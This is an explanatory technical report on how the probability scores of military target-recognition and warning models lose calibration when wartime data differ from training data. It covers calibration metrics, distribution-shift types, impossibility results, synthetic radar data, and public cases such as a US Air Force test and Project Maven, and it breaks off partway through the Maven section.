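# Calibration of military machine-learning estimates when war changes the data

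## What it means for a machine's probability to be calibrated

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the events occur. Of all the cases to which it assigns 0.9, 90 percent turn out true, and of those at 0.6, 60 percent do. Weather forecasters developed many of the standard ways to measure this, and machine-learning researchers adopted them. Calibration matters to armed forces because target-recognition and warning software attaches a number between 0 and 1 to what it reports, and because developers build that software on data from peacetime or past wars.

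A detector might label an object in a drone's video as a tank and give that label a score of 0.87. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software, which detects and classifies military objects in sensor data, compares a radar image with the vehicle types in its library and reports a target identification score for the best match. A warning model might give a district a 0.2 chance of an attack in the coming week. Each of these numbers is called the model's *confidence*, whether or not it is accurate.

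Suppliers often describe such numbers as probabilities. The commercial satellite-imagery company Planet tells customers, in *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds?*, that the score on each detection indicates how likely it is to be a true positive. Capella Space, a commercial radar-satellite company, is more careful. Its ship-detection documentation lists separate fields for the model's original confidence and the probability that the detection is real. In *Enabling Confidence in AI*, a slide deck from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Jacobs calls the "probabilities" that conventional machine learning produces "notional", with no tie to an underlying distribution. Jacobs is concerned with target discrimination and tracking, and suggests that sound statistical confidence could move human oversight of tactical defences "to a higher level". More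 would then depend on the number, because people would watch individual decisions less closely.

### How a network produces its confidence

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one raw score for each class it can assign. Suppose the scores for one image are 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. A function called softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. This gives 0.84 for tank, 0.11 for truck and 0.04 for bus. These values are positive and sum to 1 (up to rounding), as probabilities must.

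That is all softmax guarantees. Neither the exponential nor the division involves a count of how often objects with such scores proved to be tanks. Double the raw scores to 8, 4 and 2, and the confidence in "tank" rises from 0.84 to 0.98, though the order of the classes is the same and nobody has looked at the object again. (Temperature scaling, a common repair, runs this in reverse and divides the raw scores by a constant.)

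The outputs can also mislead because they must sum to 1. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus. The classifier has no other category, so it must divide the full probability between cat and dog. A picture of a cat and a dog together may score 0.5 for each, which looks like uncertainty even if the features of both animals are clear.

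Training gives some reason to hope for calibrated probabilities. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the correct class falls. In expectation, only the true probabilities minimise it. But a network trains on a finite set of examples. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that once the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, its confidence keeps rising, because higher confidence still reduces the penalty. In the paper's experiment with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent over a stretch of training in which the network overfitted to the log-likelihood and its probabilities got worse.

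Only measurement can justify calling a model's output a probability. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) argues that the term is justified by a low calibration error, not by the use of softmax.

### The definition, and a detector to try it on

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

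A machine's probability is calibrated if, among all cases that receive confidence p, the share of correct answers is p. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a tank?", the share of cases where the true answer is "yes" replaces the share of correct answers (*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, 2023).

The equation describes a collection of cases, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. If a model gives a 0.2 chance of an attack and the attack comes, that alone doesn't prove the model wrong. The probability in the equation also depends on a particular distribution of inputs and correct labels. A test on a training range in one country shows whether the model is calibrated for cases like those on that range. The equation may not hold for a different mix of vehicles, terrain and weather.

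A hypothetical detector marks 200 objects as possible tanks. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.9, and inspectors later find that 75 of these are tanks. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 of these are tanks. The detector is calibrated at 0.6 but overconfident by 15 percentage points at 0.9.

A *reliability diagram* plots this, with confidence on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A model is overconfident where its points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. The detector has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one below it, at (0.9, 0.75). Most models produce many confidence values, so analysts first sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and plot one point per bin. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues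 point out, so a large gap may come from only a few objects.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, take the absolute gap between average confidence and observed frequency, multiply it by the bin's share of all cases, and add up the results:

ECE = (100/200) × |0.75 − 0.9| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.6| = 0.075.

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. For the detector it is 0.15, from the detections at 0.9. A commander would arguably want this figure, since those detections are the most likely to prompt action.

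ECE has weaknesses that matter when verified cases are scarce. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that it depends on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets. The invented detector's ECE rises from 0.075 to 0.39 if each of its 200 detections gets its own bin, because every observed frequency is then either 0 or 1. If a perfectly calibrated model has only ten cases at 0.9, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07 in that bin, nearly as large as the invented detector's original ECE.

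### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* needs no bins. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade weather forecasters that would not tempt them to state something other than what they believed. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the score is the average of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't". Zero is perfect. (Brier's original formula adds up the squares for both outcomes, so its values for such events are twice as large.)

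Among the objects to which the detector gave a probability of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 for each of the 75 tanks and 0.81 for each of the 25 other objects, for a total of 21. Among those it gave 0.6, the squared error is 0.16 for each of the 60 tanks and 0.36 for each of the 40 other objects, for a total of 24. The average over all 200 objects is 45/200, or 0.225.

If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that ECE is not proper, so a trivial forecast can achieve a perfect ECE.

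The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes it as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty:

- Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. It measures miscalibration, so smaller is better, despite the name. For the detector it is half of 0.15², or 0.01125.
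- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, and larger is better. Of the 200 objects 135 are tanks, a base rate of 0.675, and the two groups lie 0.075 above and below it, which gives 0.005625.
- Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate: 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.219375. It depends only on the cases and not on the model.

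The sum is 0.01125 − 0.005625 + 0.219375 = 0.225, as before.

Siegert also shows that the parts of the Brier score are differences between scores. If the detector's 0.9 is replaced with the observed 0.75 and its 0.6 is left alone, the Brier score falls from 0.225 to 0.21375. The difference, 0.01125, is the reliability term, so the term measures how much perfect recalibration on these same cases would improve the score. Giving every object the base rate of 0.675 instead produces a score of 0.219375, which is the uncertainty term. This is also better than the detector's original score, because the detector's overconfidence raises its score more than its weak ability to tell tanks from other objects lowers it.

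The Brier score is also insensitive to the probabilities of very rare or very frequent events, as Ovadia and colleagues note. This matters for attack forecasts, which often concern rare events. Suppose attacks occur on 1 percent of district-days. A model that always predicts a probability of 0.01 scores 0.0099, and one that always predicts 0.001, understating the danger tenfold, scores 0.00998. The scores differ by less than 0.0001, even though the two forecasts mean very different things to a planner.

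### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration come apart

*Discrimination* is how well a model's scores separate true cases from false ones. In *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of training slides from Environment Canada, Wilson treats it as a separate check from the reliability diagram and measures it with the relative operating characteristic. This curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold for a "yes" changes. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so a model that turned every 0.9 into 0.99 and every 0.6 into 0.95 would have the same one.

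A model could assign other sets of confidences to the same 200 objects. In the table, accuracy is the share of correct answers when any confidence above 0.5 counts as "tank".

| Confidence assigned | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as issued | 67.5% | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.225 |
| 0.75 and 0.6, after correction | 67.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.214 |
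| 0.675 for every object | 67.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.219 |
| 0.99 for every tank, 0.9 for everything else | 67.5% | 0.299 | 0.263 | 0.219 | 0.263 |

All four models label everything a tank, so they have the same accuracy. The one that always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless, since it gives an operator no reason to look at one object before another. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) makes the same point about a classifier that always outputs 0.5 on a balanced problem. With a threshold of 0.95, the model in the last row separates tanks from other objects without error, but its outputs are very poor as probabilities. None of the 65 objects it gives a 90 percent chance of being a tank is one, and its Brier score is the worst in the table.

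Among real classifiers, too, the more accurate one can be less well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs from the web. ConvNeXt, a recent design, was right 86.2 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8 percent of the time but had a lower ECE, 0.038.

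Whether networks tend to be overconfident or underconfident has also changed from one generation to the next. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks then in use were overconfident, unlike the smaller ones of a decade before. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reported that the newest image models were among the best calibrated. Hekler and colleagues later found that newer models were underconfident on data like their training data. The pattern they found on web photographs did not hold for the four sets of medical images they also tested, where convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were consistently better calibrated than transformers. A classifier of military vehicles in radar or infrared images is also a specialised model, so its developers would have to measure its calibration directly. In one US Air Force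 test, a target-recognition model showed 90 percent confidence but only about 25 percent accuracy, a far wider gap than in any of these benchmarks.

### Errors that cancel between groups

In the earlier example, 60 of the detector's 100 detections at 0.6 were tanks. Suppose half the detections came from a camera and half from a radar, and that 40 of the camera's 50 were tanks but only 20 of the radar's 50 were. The camera detections should have been scored 0.8 and the radar detections 0.4. The two errors cancel when the detections are pooled, so the point sits exactly on the diagonal. But an operator who sees only the radar feed gets a probability that is 20 percentage points too high. If cloud grounds the camera drones for a week and every detection comes from the radar, the detector is no longer calibrated even on average, though neither sensor has changed.

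This kind of cancellation appears in the results of *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), which tests a civilian model that maps land cover from optical and radar satellite images. The model's ECE is 0.0065 on cloud-free areas, 0.0053 on cloudy areas and 0.0046 on all areas together. If the errors in the two areas ran in the same direction at every level of confidence, the pooled figure would be a weighted average of the other two and could not fall below both, so some of the errors must run in opposite directions. Errors this small do no harm here, but large ones can cancel in the same way. Two rival models in the same comparison were consistently overconfident under cloud.

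The remedy in principle is to require calibration within groups. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated on every group in a specified collection, including groups that overlap. They were concerned with fairness in decisions such as loans. A lender who assigns every member of a community the community's average chance of repayment is calibrated for that community but fails the members who would certainly repay. They require calibration only on groups that could have been identified from the available data, since no forecaster can be expected to be calibrated on a group that can be identified only in hindsight.

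*Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that multicalibration depends on the groups chosen beforehand and may overlook others. This limit matters in war because testers can choose obvious groups, such as sensor, range and season, but won't know to include tanks under a new kind of netting until the netting appears. For the groups they know about, testers can at least report the worst result. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) does this by computing an ECE for each group and taking the largest, so that the average doesn't hide a small group's error.

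### Two other uses of the word

Engineers also calibrate sensors, adjusting a radar until the range it measures to a reflector matches the surveyed distance, or a thermal camera until it gives the right temperature for a heated plate. In this report, calibration refers to the probabilities a model outputs, and a classifier can be badly overconfident even when the sensor supplying its data is perfectly adjusted.

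Researchers who study how people use machines use "calibrated trust" to mean that a person relies on a machine about as much as its performance warrants. The term describes the operator's attitude rather than the machine's probabilities. Good probabilities make well-placed trust easier but don't guarantee it. An operator may ignore a detector whose probabilities are excellent, while another may learn to discount an overconfident detector and so trust it appropriately even though its probabilities are wrong.

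### Noise in the world and lack of data

A confidence of 0.6 can arise for two reasons. The image may be so blurred that a tank and a truck look alike, and no amount of further training data would help the model tell them apart. Ovadia and colleagues call this inherent ambiguity in the input *aleatoric* uncertainty. Or the image may be sharp but show a type of vehicle that the training data hardly covered. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited data and can be reduced with more data.

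Moving to a new theatre should in itself raise only the second kind of uncertainty, because the model has little data about the unfamiliar terrain, paint, vehicles and habits there. A vehicle at a given distance, seen through the same sensor in the same air, is equally hard to make out in any country. The new place may well be dustier, which would raise the first kind of uncertainty too, but dust would have the same effect at home. A model that accounted for its lack of data would assign lower confidence in the new theatre, with the largest reductions on the inputs least like its training data.

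*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a decade of warnings about softmax outputs. One is that they reflect total uncertainty without isolating the model's own, which leads to false confidence when the data shift. Ovadia and colleagues tested an extreme shift. They trained networks by several methods to recognise handwritten digits, then fed them images from a different dataset, none of which belonged to any of the ten classes. The networks should have spread their probability thinly across the classes, but most of the methods gave high confidence.

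It is debatable how general this failure is. In a common type of network, magnifying an input also magnifies the raw scores and raises confidence, so simple two-dimensional illustrations show confidence continuing to rise far from the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that these illustrations are misleading about real images. Brightening the pixels of a digit, for example, doesn't change which digit it is, so a confident answer is not a mistake. On this account, a deep network's confidence depends on how strongly the features it has learned appear in the input and how familiar their combination is, so an unusual combination can lower confidence. Only testing a model on vehicles missing from its training data can establish whether its confidence falls far enough on them.

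## How the data change between peacetime and war

A detector trained in peacetime meets different images and different vehicles in war. Researchers call any such difference *distribution shift* and sort shifts by what changes. Let x stand for an image and y for its correct label, here "military" or "civilian". P describes how often images and labels occur together in the old data, and Q describes the same for the new theatre. P splits into factors in two ways:

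P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

Here P(x) is how often an image occurs, P(y | x) is the chance of a label given the image, P(y) is the base rate of a class, and P(x | y) is how images vary within that class. Q splits in the same way.

- *Covariate shift*: Q(x) differs from P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x). A detector trained over yellow desert flies over green jungle. The backgrounds are new, but the same image would still get the same label.
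- *Label shift*: Q(y) differs from P(y), but Q(x | y) = P(x | y). A higher share of the vehicles on the road is military, while military and civilian vehicles each look as they did before.
- *Concept shift*: Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x) because an appearance has changed its meaning. An army takes a civilian truck model into use, and a photograph that deserved the label "civilian" last year now deserves "military".
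- *Out-of-distribution input*: P(x) is practically zero for an image that does occur under Q. The enemy fields a vehicle type that nobody has photographed. If the type needs a label of its own, P(y) is zero for that label too.

In a real campaign, these shifts occur together. An army that moves from desert into farmland meets new backgrounds, a new share of military traffic and requisitioned trucks. Users of the Pentagon's Project Maven have reported drops in accuracy between theatres, but such a drop alone is not enough to identify which shift caused it.

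### Which shifts leave calibration repairable

Covariate shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged, so a model that output exactly P(y | x) would need no recalibration. Real models are at best calibrated on average over all the images that share a score, and that average changes when the mix of images changes, as it did for the detector whose camera and radar errors cancelled.

The usual fix is to weight each old labelled case by Q(x)/P(x), so that the few desert images with trees count for more, and then recalibrate on the weighted cases. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that do this with temperature scaling. Both estimate the weights from unlabelled images of the new setting, which a drone can collect on its first flight. But weighting cannot work if the old data contain no images like the new ones, for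 example if none of the desert images shows a tree.

Label shift can also be corrected with unlabelled images, if the model's old error rates are known. Unlabelled images aren't enough to correct concept shift, because a requisitioned truck looks exactly as it did before. The correction requires fresh labels or outside information, such as a report that the army has taken the trucks.

If a vehicle type is missing from the training data, software may still detect that the image is unusual and withhold a label. Sightline Intelligence, which sells such software for drones, takes this approach, according to the trade publication Unmanned Systems Technology. Withholding a label avoids a false one, but producing a calibrated probability that the new vehicle is military requires labelled examples of it.

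### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a detector scores each vehicle's probability of being military as either 0.9 or 0.1. Its developers test it on 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles. It gives a score of 0.9 to 900 of the military vehicles and 100 of the civilian ones, and 0.1 to the rest. The detector is calibrated on this test because 900 of the 1,000 vehicles that score 0.9 are military, as are 100 of the 1,000 that score 0.1.

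The detector then monitors a road where only 5 percent of vehicles are military. Of 2,000 vehicles, 100 are military and 1,900 are civilian. The detector gives a score of 0.9 to 90 of the military vehicles and 190 of the civilian ones. Only 90 of the 280 vehicles with that score, or 32 percent, are military.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. Military vehicles receive the score 0.9 nine times as often as civilian ones (90 percent against 10 percent), so the score has a *likelihood ratio* of 9. Multiplying the odds that a vehicle is military before seeing its score by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. On the test, the odds before were 1 to 1, so the odds after are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. On the road, the odds before are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, so the odds after are 9 to 19, a probability of 9/28 ≈ 0.32.

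The table applies the same calculation to other scores from a model that was calibrated where half of all vehicles were military.

| Score | Correct value at 5% military | At 20% military | At 95% military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.994 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

On the quiet road, a vehicle with an original score of 0.994 has only a 90 percent chance of being military. Near the front, where nearly everything on the road is military, the same detector is underconfident. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) and much earlier work estimate this ratio.

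The new base rate can come from the unlabelled images themselves. On the road, 280 of 2,000 vehicles, or 14 percent, scored 0.9. If q is the share of military vehicles, then

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.14,

and q is 0.05. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) develops this idea for any classifier, including one whose scores are uncalibrated. A rival approach searches for the base rates that make the new scores most likely. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends calibrating the model on old data before doing so. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) shows why with a two-class example, in which the error in the estimated base rate grows with both the model's miscalibration and the size of the shift. The correction therefore works best for a model that was well calibrated at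 home.

### When a class stops looking the same

All of this assumes that Q(x | y) = P(x | y). One reason to expect this is that objects cause sensor readings, much as diseases cause symptoms, and an outbreak makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Camouflage, mud, snow, battle damage and a new sensor break the assumption because each changes how a vehicle looks in the image.

Suppose crews on the same road hang nets over their vehicles, and only 50 of the 100 military vehicles now score 0.9. Together with the 190 civilian vehicles that get this score, they make up 240 vehicles, or 12 percent of the traffic. The equation then returns a base rate of 2.5 percent, half the true figure, and the corrected probability that a low-scoring vehicle is military is 0.003. The true proportion is 50 of 1,760, or 0.028, about ten times higher. This error cannot be detected from the scores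 alone, because a road with 2.5 percent military vehicles and no nets would produce the same 12 percent.

The list of classes must also stay the same. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates a model's calibration error in a new setting from unlabelled data, but only if every class in the new setting also occurs in the old data. Software may not detect a mismatch between the lists. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), the labelling standard for a new group of patients lacked one of the classes. The procedures tested did not detect this, and correcting it required the documentation. Two allied armies with different vehicle catalogues could have the same problem.

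The images also don't show which kind of shift has occurred. Before the nets went up, 14 percent of vehicles scored 0.9. Under label shift, 5 percent of the traffic is military and the 0.9 should be 0.32. Under covariate shift, the scores are still correct, so about 21 percent of the traffic is military (0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1). Both explanations fit the same scores. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to prove that a method that correctly estimates a classifier's error under one of these assumptions must get it wrong under the other.

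### Two theatres with identical images

By the same reasoning, no method can guarantee calibration in a new theatre if it has only old labelled data and new unlabelled data. The argument has four premises.

1. The method receives labelled images from the old theatre and unlabelled images from the new one, and nothing else.
2. Its probabilities depend only on what it receives, so identical data lead to identical probabilities. (A method that also draws random numbers will produce the same spread of probabilities.)
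3. Two possible theatres can agree in all of these data and differ in their true labels.
4. Whether the probabilities are calibrated depends on the true labels.

It follows that the method behaves identically in both theatres, although the correct probabilities differ.

Two theatres can produce identical photographs even when the army holds most of the trucks in one and few in the other. In the old data, half the trucks of a certain model might have belonged to an army. Theatres A and B each have 1,000 trucks of this model, all unmarked. The army has requisitioned 900 of them in A and 100 in B, and farmers drive the rest. The trucks use the same roads at the same hours in both theatres, and every photograph from A has an identical counterpart from B.

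The method's average probability for these trucks is the same in A as in B, whatever probabilities it gives them. Calibrated probabilities must average out to the base rate, which is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, so the method can't be calibrated in both. The expected calibration error is at least the gap between the average probability and the base rate. The errors in the two theatres therefore add up to at least 0.8, and at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Even giving every truck a probability of 0.5 produces an error of 0.4 in both. A million more photographs would not lower these minimums, because the new photographs would match too.

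The published proofs use the same device, though most of them concern accuracy or prediction sets instead of calibrated probabilities. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) construct two ways of labelling the new inputs, and a learning algorithm can't tell which one applies. Any classifier's error rates under the two labellings add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

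Their result is stronger than the truck example in that it holds even under covariate shift. They place the old inputs at the odd-numbered points along a line and the new inputs at the even-numbered points. No input occurs in both sets, so knowing that the same input keeps the same label doesn't help to label the new points. Likewise, hardly any photograph recurs exactly. Covariate shift therefore helps only when combined with a further assumption, such as that similar images have similar labels.

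They also show how much the weighting method depends on such assumptions. In two tasks with indistinguishable training data, weighting the old cases to resemble the new inputs drives the error towards zero in one and towards 100 percent in the other. In the second task, ignoring the new inputs would have worked well.

Later work has extended the limit:

- Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions about how the two settings are related, the number of examples required grows without bound as the range of possible inputs grows. They also identify settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled, so unlabelled images do have a provable value.
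- *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a case in which no amount of old labelled and new unlabelled data reveals which of two features to rely on, because the alternatives differ only in how the new data are labelled.
- Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, considers methods that return a set of possible labels. If the set must contain the true label 90 percent of the time however the new labels fall, then in the worst case it must contain, on average, at least 90 percent of all the labels. With ten vehicle types, that means nine of them.
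- Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for methods that must be reliable for every class separately.

The premise to dispute is the third, that two such theatres are possible. Han and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a known limit on the size of the shift, since each of these excludes some of the possible theatres in advance. Garg and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in the new setting can be worked out if and only if the old data, the new images and the assumed kind of shift together leave just one possible Q(y | x). An armed force that claims calibration in a new theatre without labels from it is therefore relying on some assumption of this kind, and should be able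 to name it. The alternative is to drop the first premise and collect outcomes in the theatre, which has its own difficulties in war.

### Objections to the argument

Real shifts are rarely as contrived as the ones in the proofs. Garg and colleagues tested how well a classifier's accuracy on new data can be predicted without labels for that data. Their method finds the confidence threshold at which the share of old images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the old data. It then uses the share of new images above the same threshold as the predicted accuracy on the new data. On most of the corrupted, re-collected and real-world datasets they tried, the prediction was within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy. On satellite images of buildings and land use, it was off by 2.7 points, while the classifier's average confidence differed from its accuracy by 33.5 points, or by 12.8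 points after recalibration on the old data.

Unlabelled images often carry more useful information about a new setting than the model's own confidence does. But the errors rose to between 7 and 18 points when familiar classes contained kinds of animals or objects missing from the training data. Something similar happens when the class "tank" comes to include a type of tank missing from the developers' data. The method also predicts only one average for the whole dataset, while an operator needs a probability for the vehicle on the screen. The results give reason to expect tolerable performance under mild shifts, but they don't guarantee it, and an enemy may choose the shift deliberately.

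A second objection is that physics limits how the data can change. A tank's hull, turret and gun have fixed dimensions, so no change of theatre will make it look like a bus from every side. Such constraints exclude many of the theatres that the proofs allow, and enough of them can even make the new distribution recoverable from unlabelled data. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves this for one family of shifts, under conditions that include that every old class is still present and that no class's range of appearances is a weighted combination of the others'.

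The strength of the objection depends on the label. Physics ties a vehicle's type to its image fairly tightly, but it ties labels such as "military" or "hostile" only loosely, because a requisitioned truck has the same shape whoever is driving it. Physics also doesn't determine the base rate.

Very broad training data may already include jungle, snow and ruined cities, in which case a new theatre isn't really new to the model. I would consider training on such data the best practical answer to covariate shift if it weren't for the sensors involved.

 

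Most broad training data consist of ordinary photographs, but many military sensors are radars or thermal cameras. Developers of radar target recognition often start with a network trained on photographs. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the features such a network has learned may not capture how objects scatter radar waves, which can limit how well it adapts to new targets and sensors.

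Broad data also can't include facts that arise after the data are collected. Training a model on 100,000 photographs of the truck in civilian use will make it more confident that the truck is civilian, even after the army has requisitioned it. Training a network until its internal features look alike in peacetime and wartime data isn't enough either. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the error on the old data is small, but the classifier fails on the new data because the appearance of each class has changed.

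### Why military data make this harder

Civilian developers who move a model to a new city can usually photograph the city and pay people to label the pictures, but armed forces often can't do the same for enemy equipment. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) say in *Soft Segmented Randomization* that it is nearly impossible to directly acquire radar images of specific military targets such as foreign tanks or aircraft. Zhou and colleagues note that even for accessible targets, radar images cost far more to collect than photographs and take expertise to label, and that the resulting datasets are often small and dominated by a few classes. MSTAR, one of the field's most widely used datasets, dates from the 1990s and covers ten types of vehicle. Recent methods score so highly on it that the scores barely distinguish them, and a buyer can learn little from those scores about how a method would perform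 in a new theatre.

Developers fill the gap with synthetic images. They build a computer model of the vehicle, estimate how each surface reflects radar waves, and trace simulated rays to predict the echo from many positions around it. If they have no three-dimensional drawings of a foreign vehicle, they can reconstruct its shape from flat drawings, photographs and video clips.

This creates a distribution shift before the system is even deployed. Kim and colleagues trace it to inaccurate vehicle models, approximations in the calculated reflections and unrealistic backgrounds. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's SAMPLE dataset, which pairs about 1,300 synthetic images with measured ones, shows the problem with backgrounds. Its simulator treats the ground as a uniform rough surface, so the brightness and graininess around the vehicle differ visibly from those in the measured image.

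P now describes the simulator, and Q(x | y) differs from P(x | y) for every class, which breaks the assumption behind the base-rate correction. The developers also decide how many images of each class to simulate, so the base rates in the training data may not match those in the theatre. If they check calibration on synthetic images held back from training, a good result shows only that the model is calibrated for simulated vehicles. Kim and colleagues try to narrow the gap between synthetic and real images by randomly varying the background and noise in the synthetic ones while preserving the strong reflections and large shapes that simulated and real vehicles share. They report more accurate recognition of measured images, but this does not show whether the model is calibrated on them.

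The radar's viewing angle can also change in war. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a small change in the direction or steepness of the radar's view can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. The same tank can then look different, and different vehicles can look more alike. SAMPLE's images cover elevation angles of only 14 to 17 degrees and directions from 10 to 80 degrees around the vehicle. If air defences force an aircraft onto another flight path, its radar may view every vehicle from an angle outside those ranges.

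A change of sensor is easier to prepare for, at least in part. Doula proposes recording the same scenes with the old and new sensors together. It uses these unlabeled pairs to train a model that translates old images into the new sensor's form, so the old labels can be reused. The method then compares the classifier's uncertainty on translated and genuine new images, and widens its sets of possible labels if the two differ. Its guarantee assumes that this difference tracks the difference in the true labels' scores, which can't be measured without labels for the new images. An air force can fly both sensors over its own vehicles at home, but the pairs will contain enemy vehicles only if both sensors have already observed them.

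## What is publicly known about military systems in new conditions

The clearest public example of a badly miscalibrated military classifier comes from a test of an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the test in December 2021, and the trade publication Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first used one sensor's slanting view of a single surface-to-surface missile. The testers then switched it to a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson said the program was then right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

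### What the Air Force test measured

Simpson's remark is evidence about calibration because it gives both a confidence, 90 percent, and an accuracy, 25 percent. If 90 percent was the program's average confidence, its expected calibration error was at least 0.65, since that error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Its Brier score was then at least 0.65², or 0.42. Giving every detection a probability of 0.25 would have produced a lower, and so better, score of 0.19.

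Chance would hardly explain the gap, even in a small test. Suppose the program reported only eight missiles, each with a confidence of 0.9, and two were real. A calibrated program would do that badly about once in 43,000 tries. This assumes the detections are independent, but eight detections from one pass over one launch site could all fail for the same reason.

The published account doesn't give the number of images, the definition of a correct answer or the way the program expressed its confidence. The 90 percent might be the success rate that developers had measured in the old conditions and expected to see again. In that case, the test showed that accuracy didn't carry over to the new conditions, but it showed nothing about the confidence attached to each detection. Simpson's wording suggests that the 90 percent was the program's own confidence, but a general's remark isn't enough to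 confirm it. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell which change lowered the accuracy.

No similar pair of figures appears to be public for any other military system. The other public cases mostly concern accuracy. They show how calibration could have failed, but they don't establish that it did.

### Project Maven's first detections

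The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. Its models now feed the Maven Smart System, a map-based targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the models find possible targets in live drone or satellite imagery and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts then review the labels. CSIS gives no figures for accuracy or calibration.

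Most of the publicly available figures on Maven come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that she conducted hundreds of interviews, that Maven's budget is secret and that the project has long been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. He also says her sources may sometimes have given her a curated view. Insiders who later improved a system may have some reason to stress how bad it used to be.

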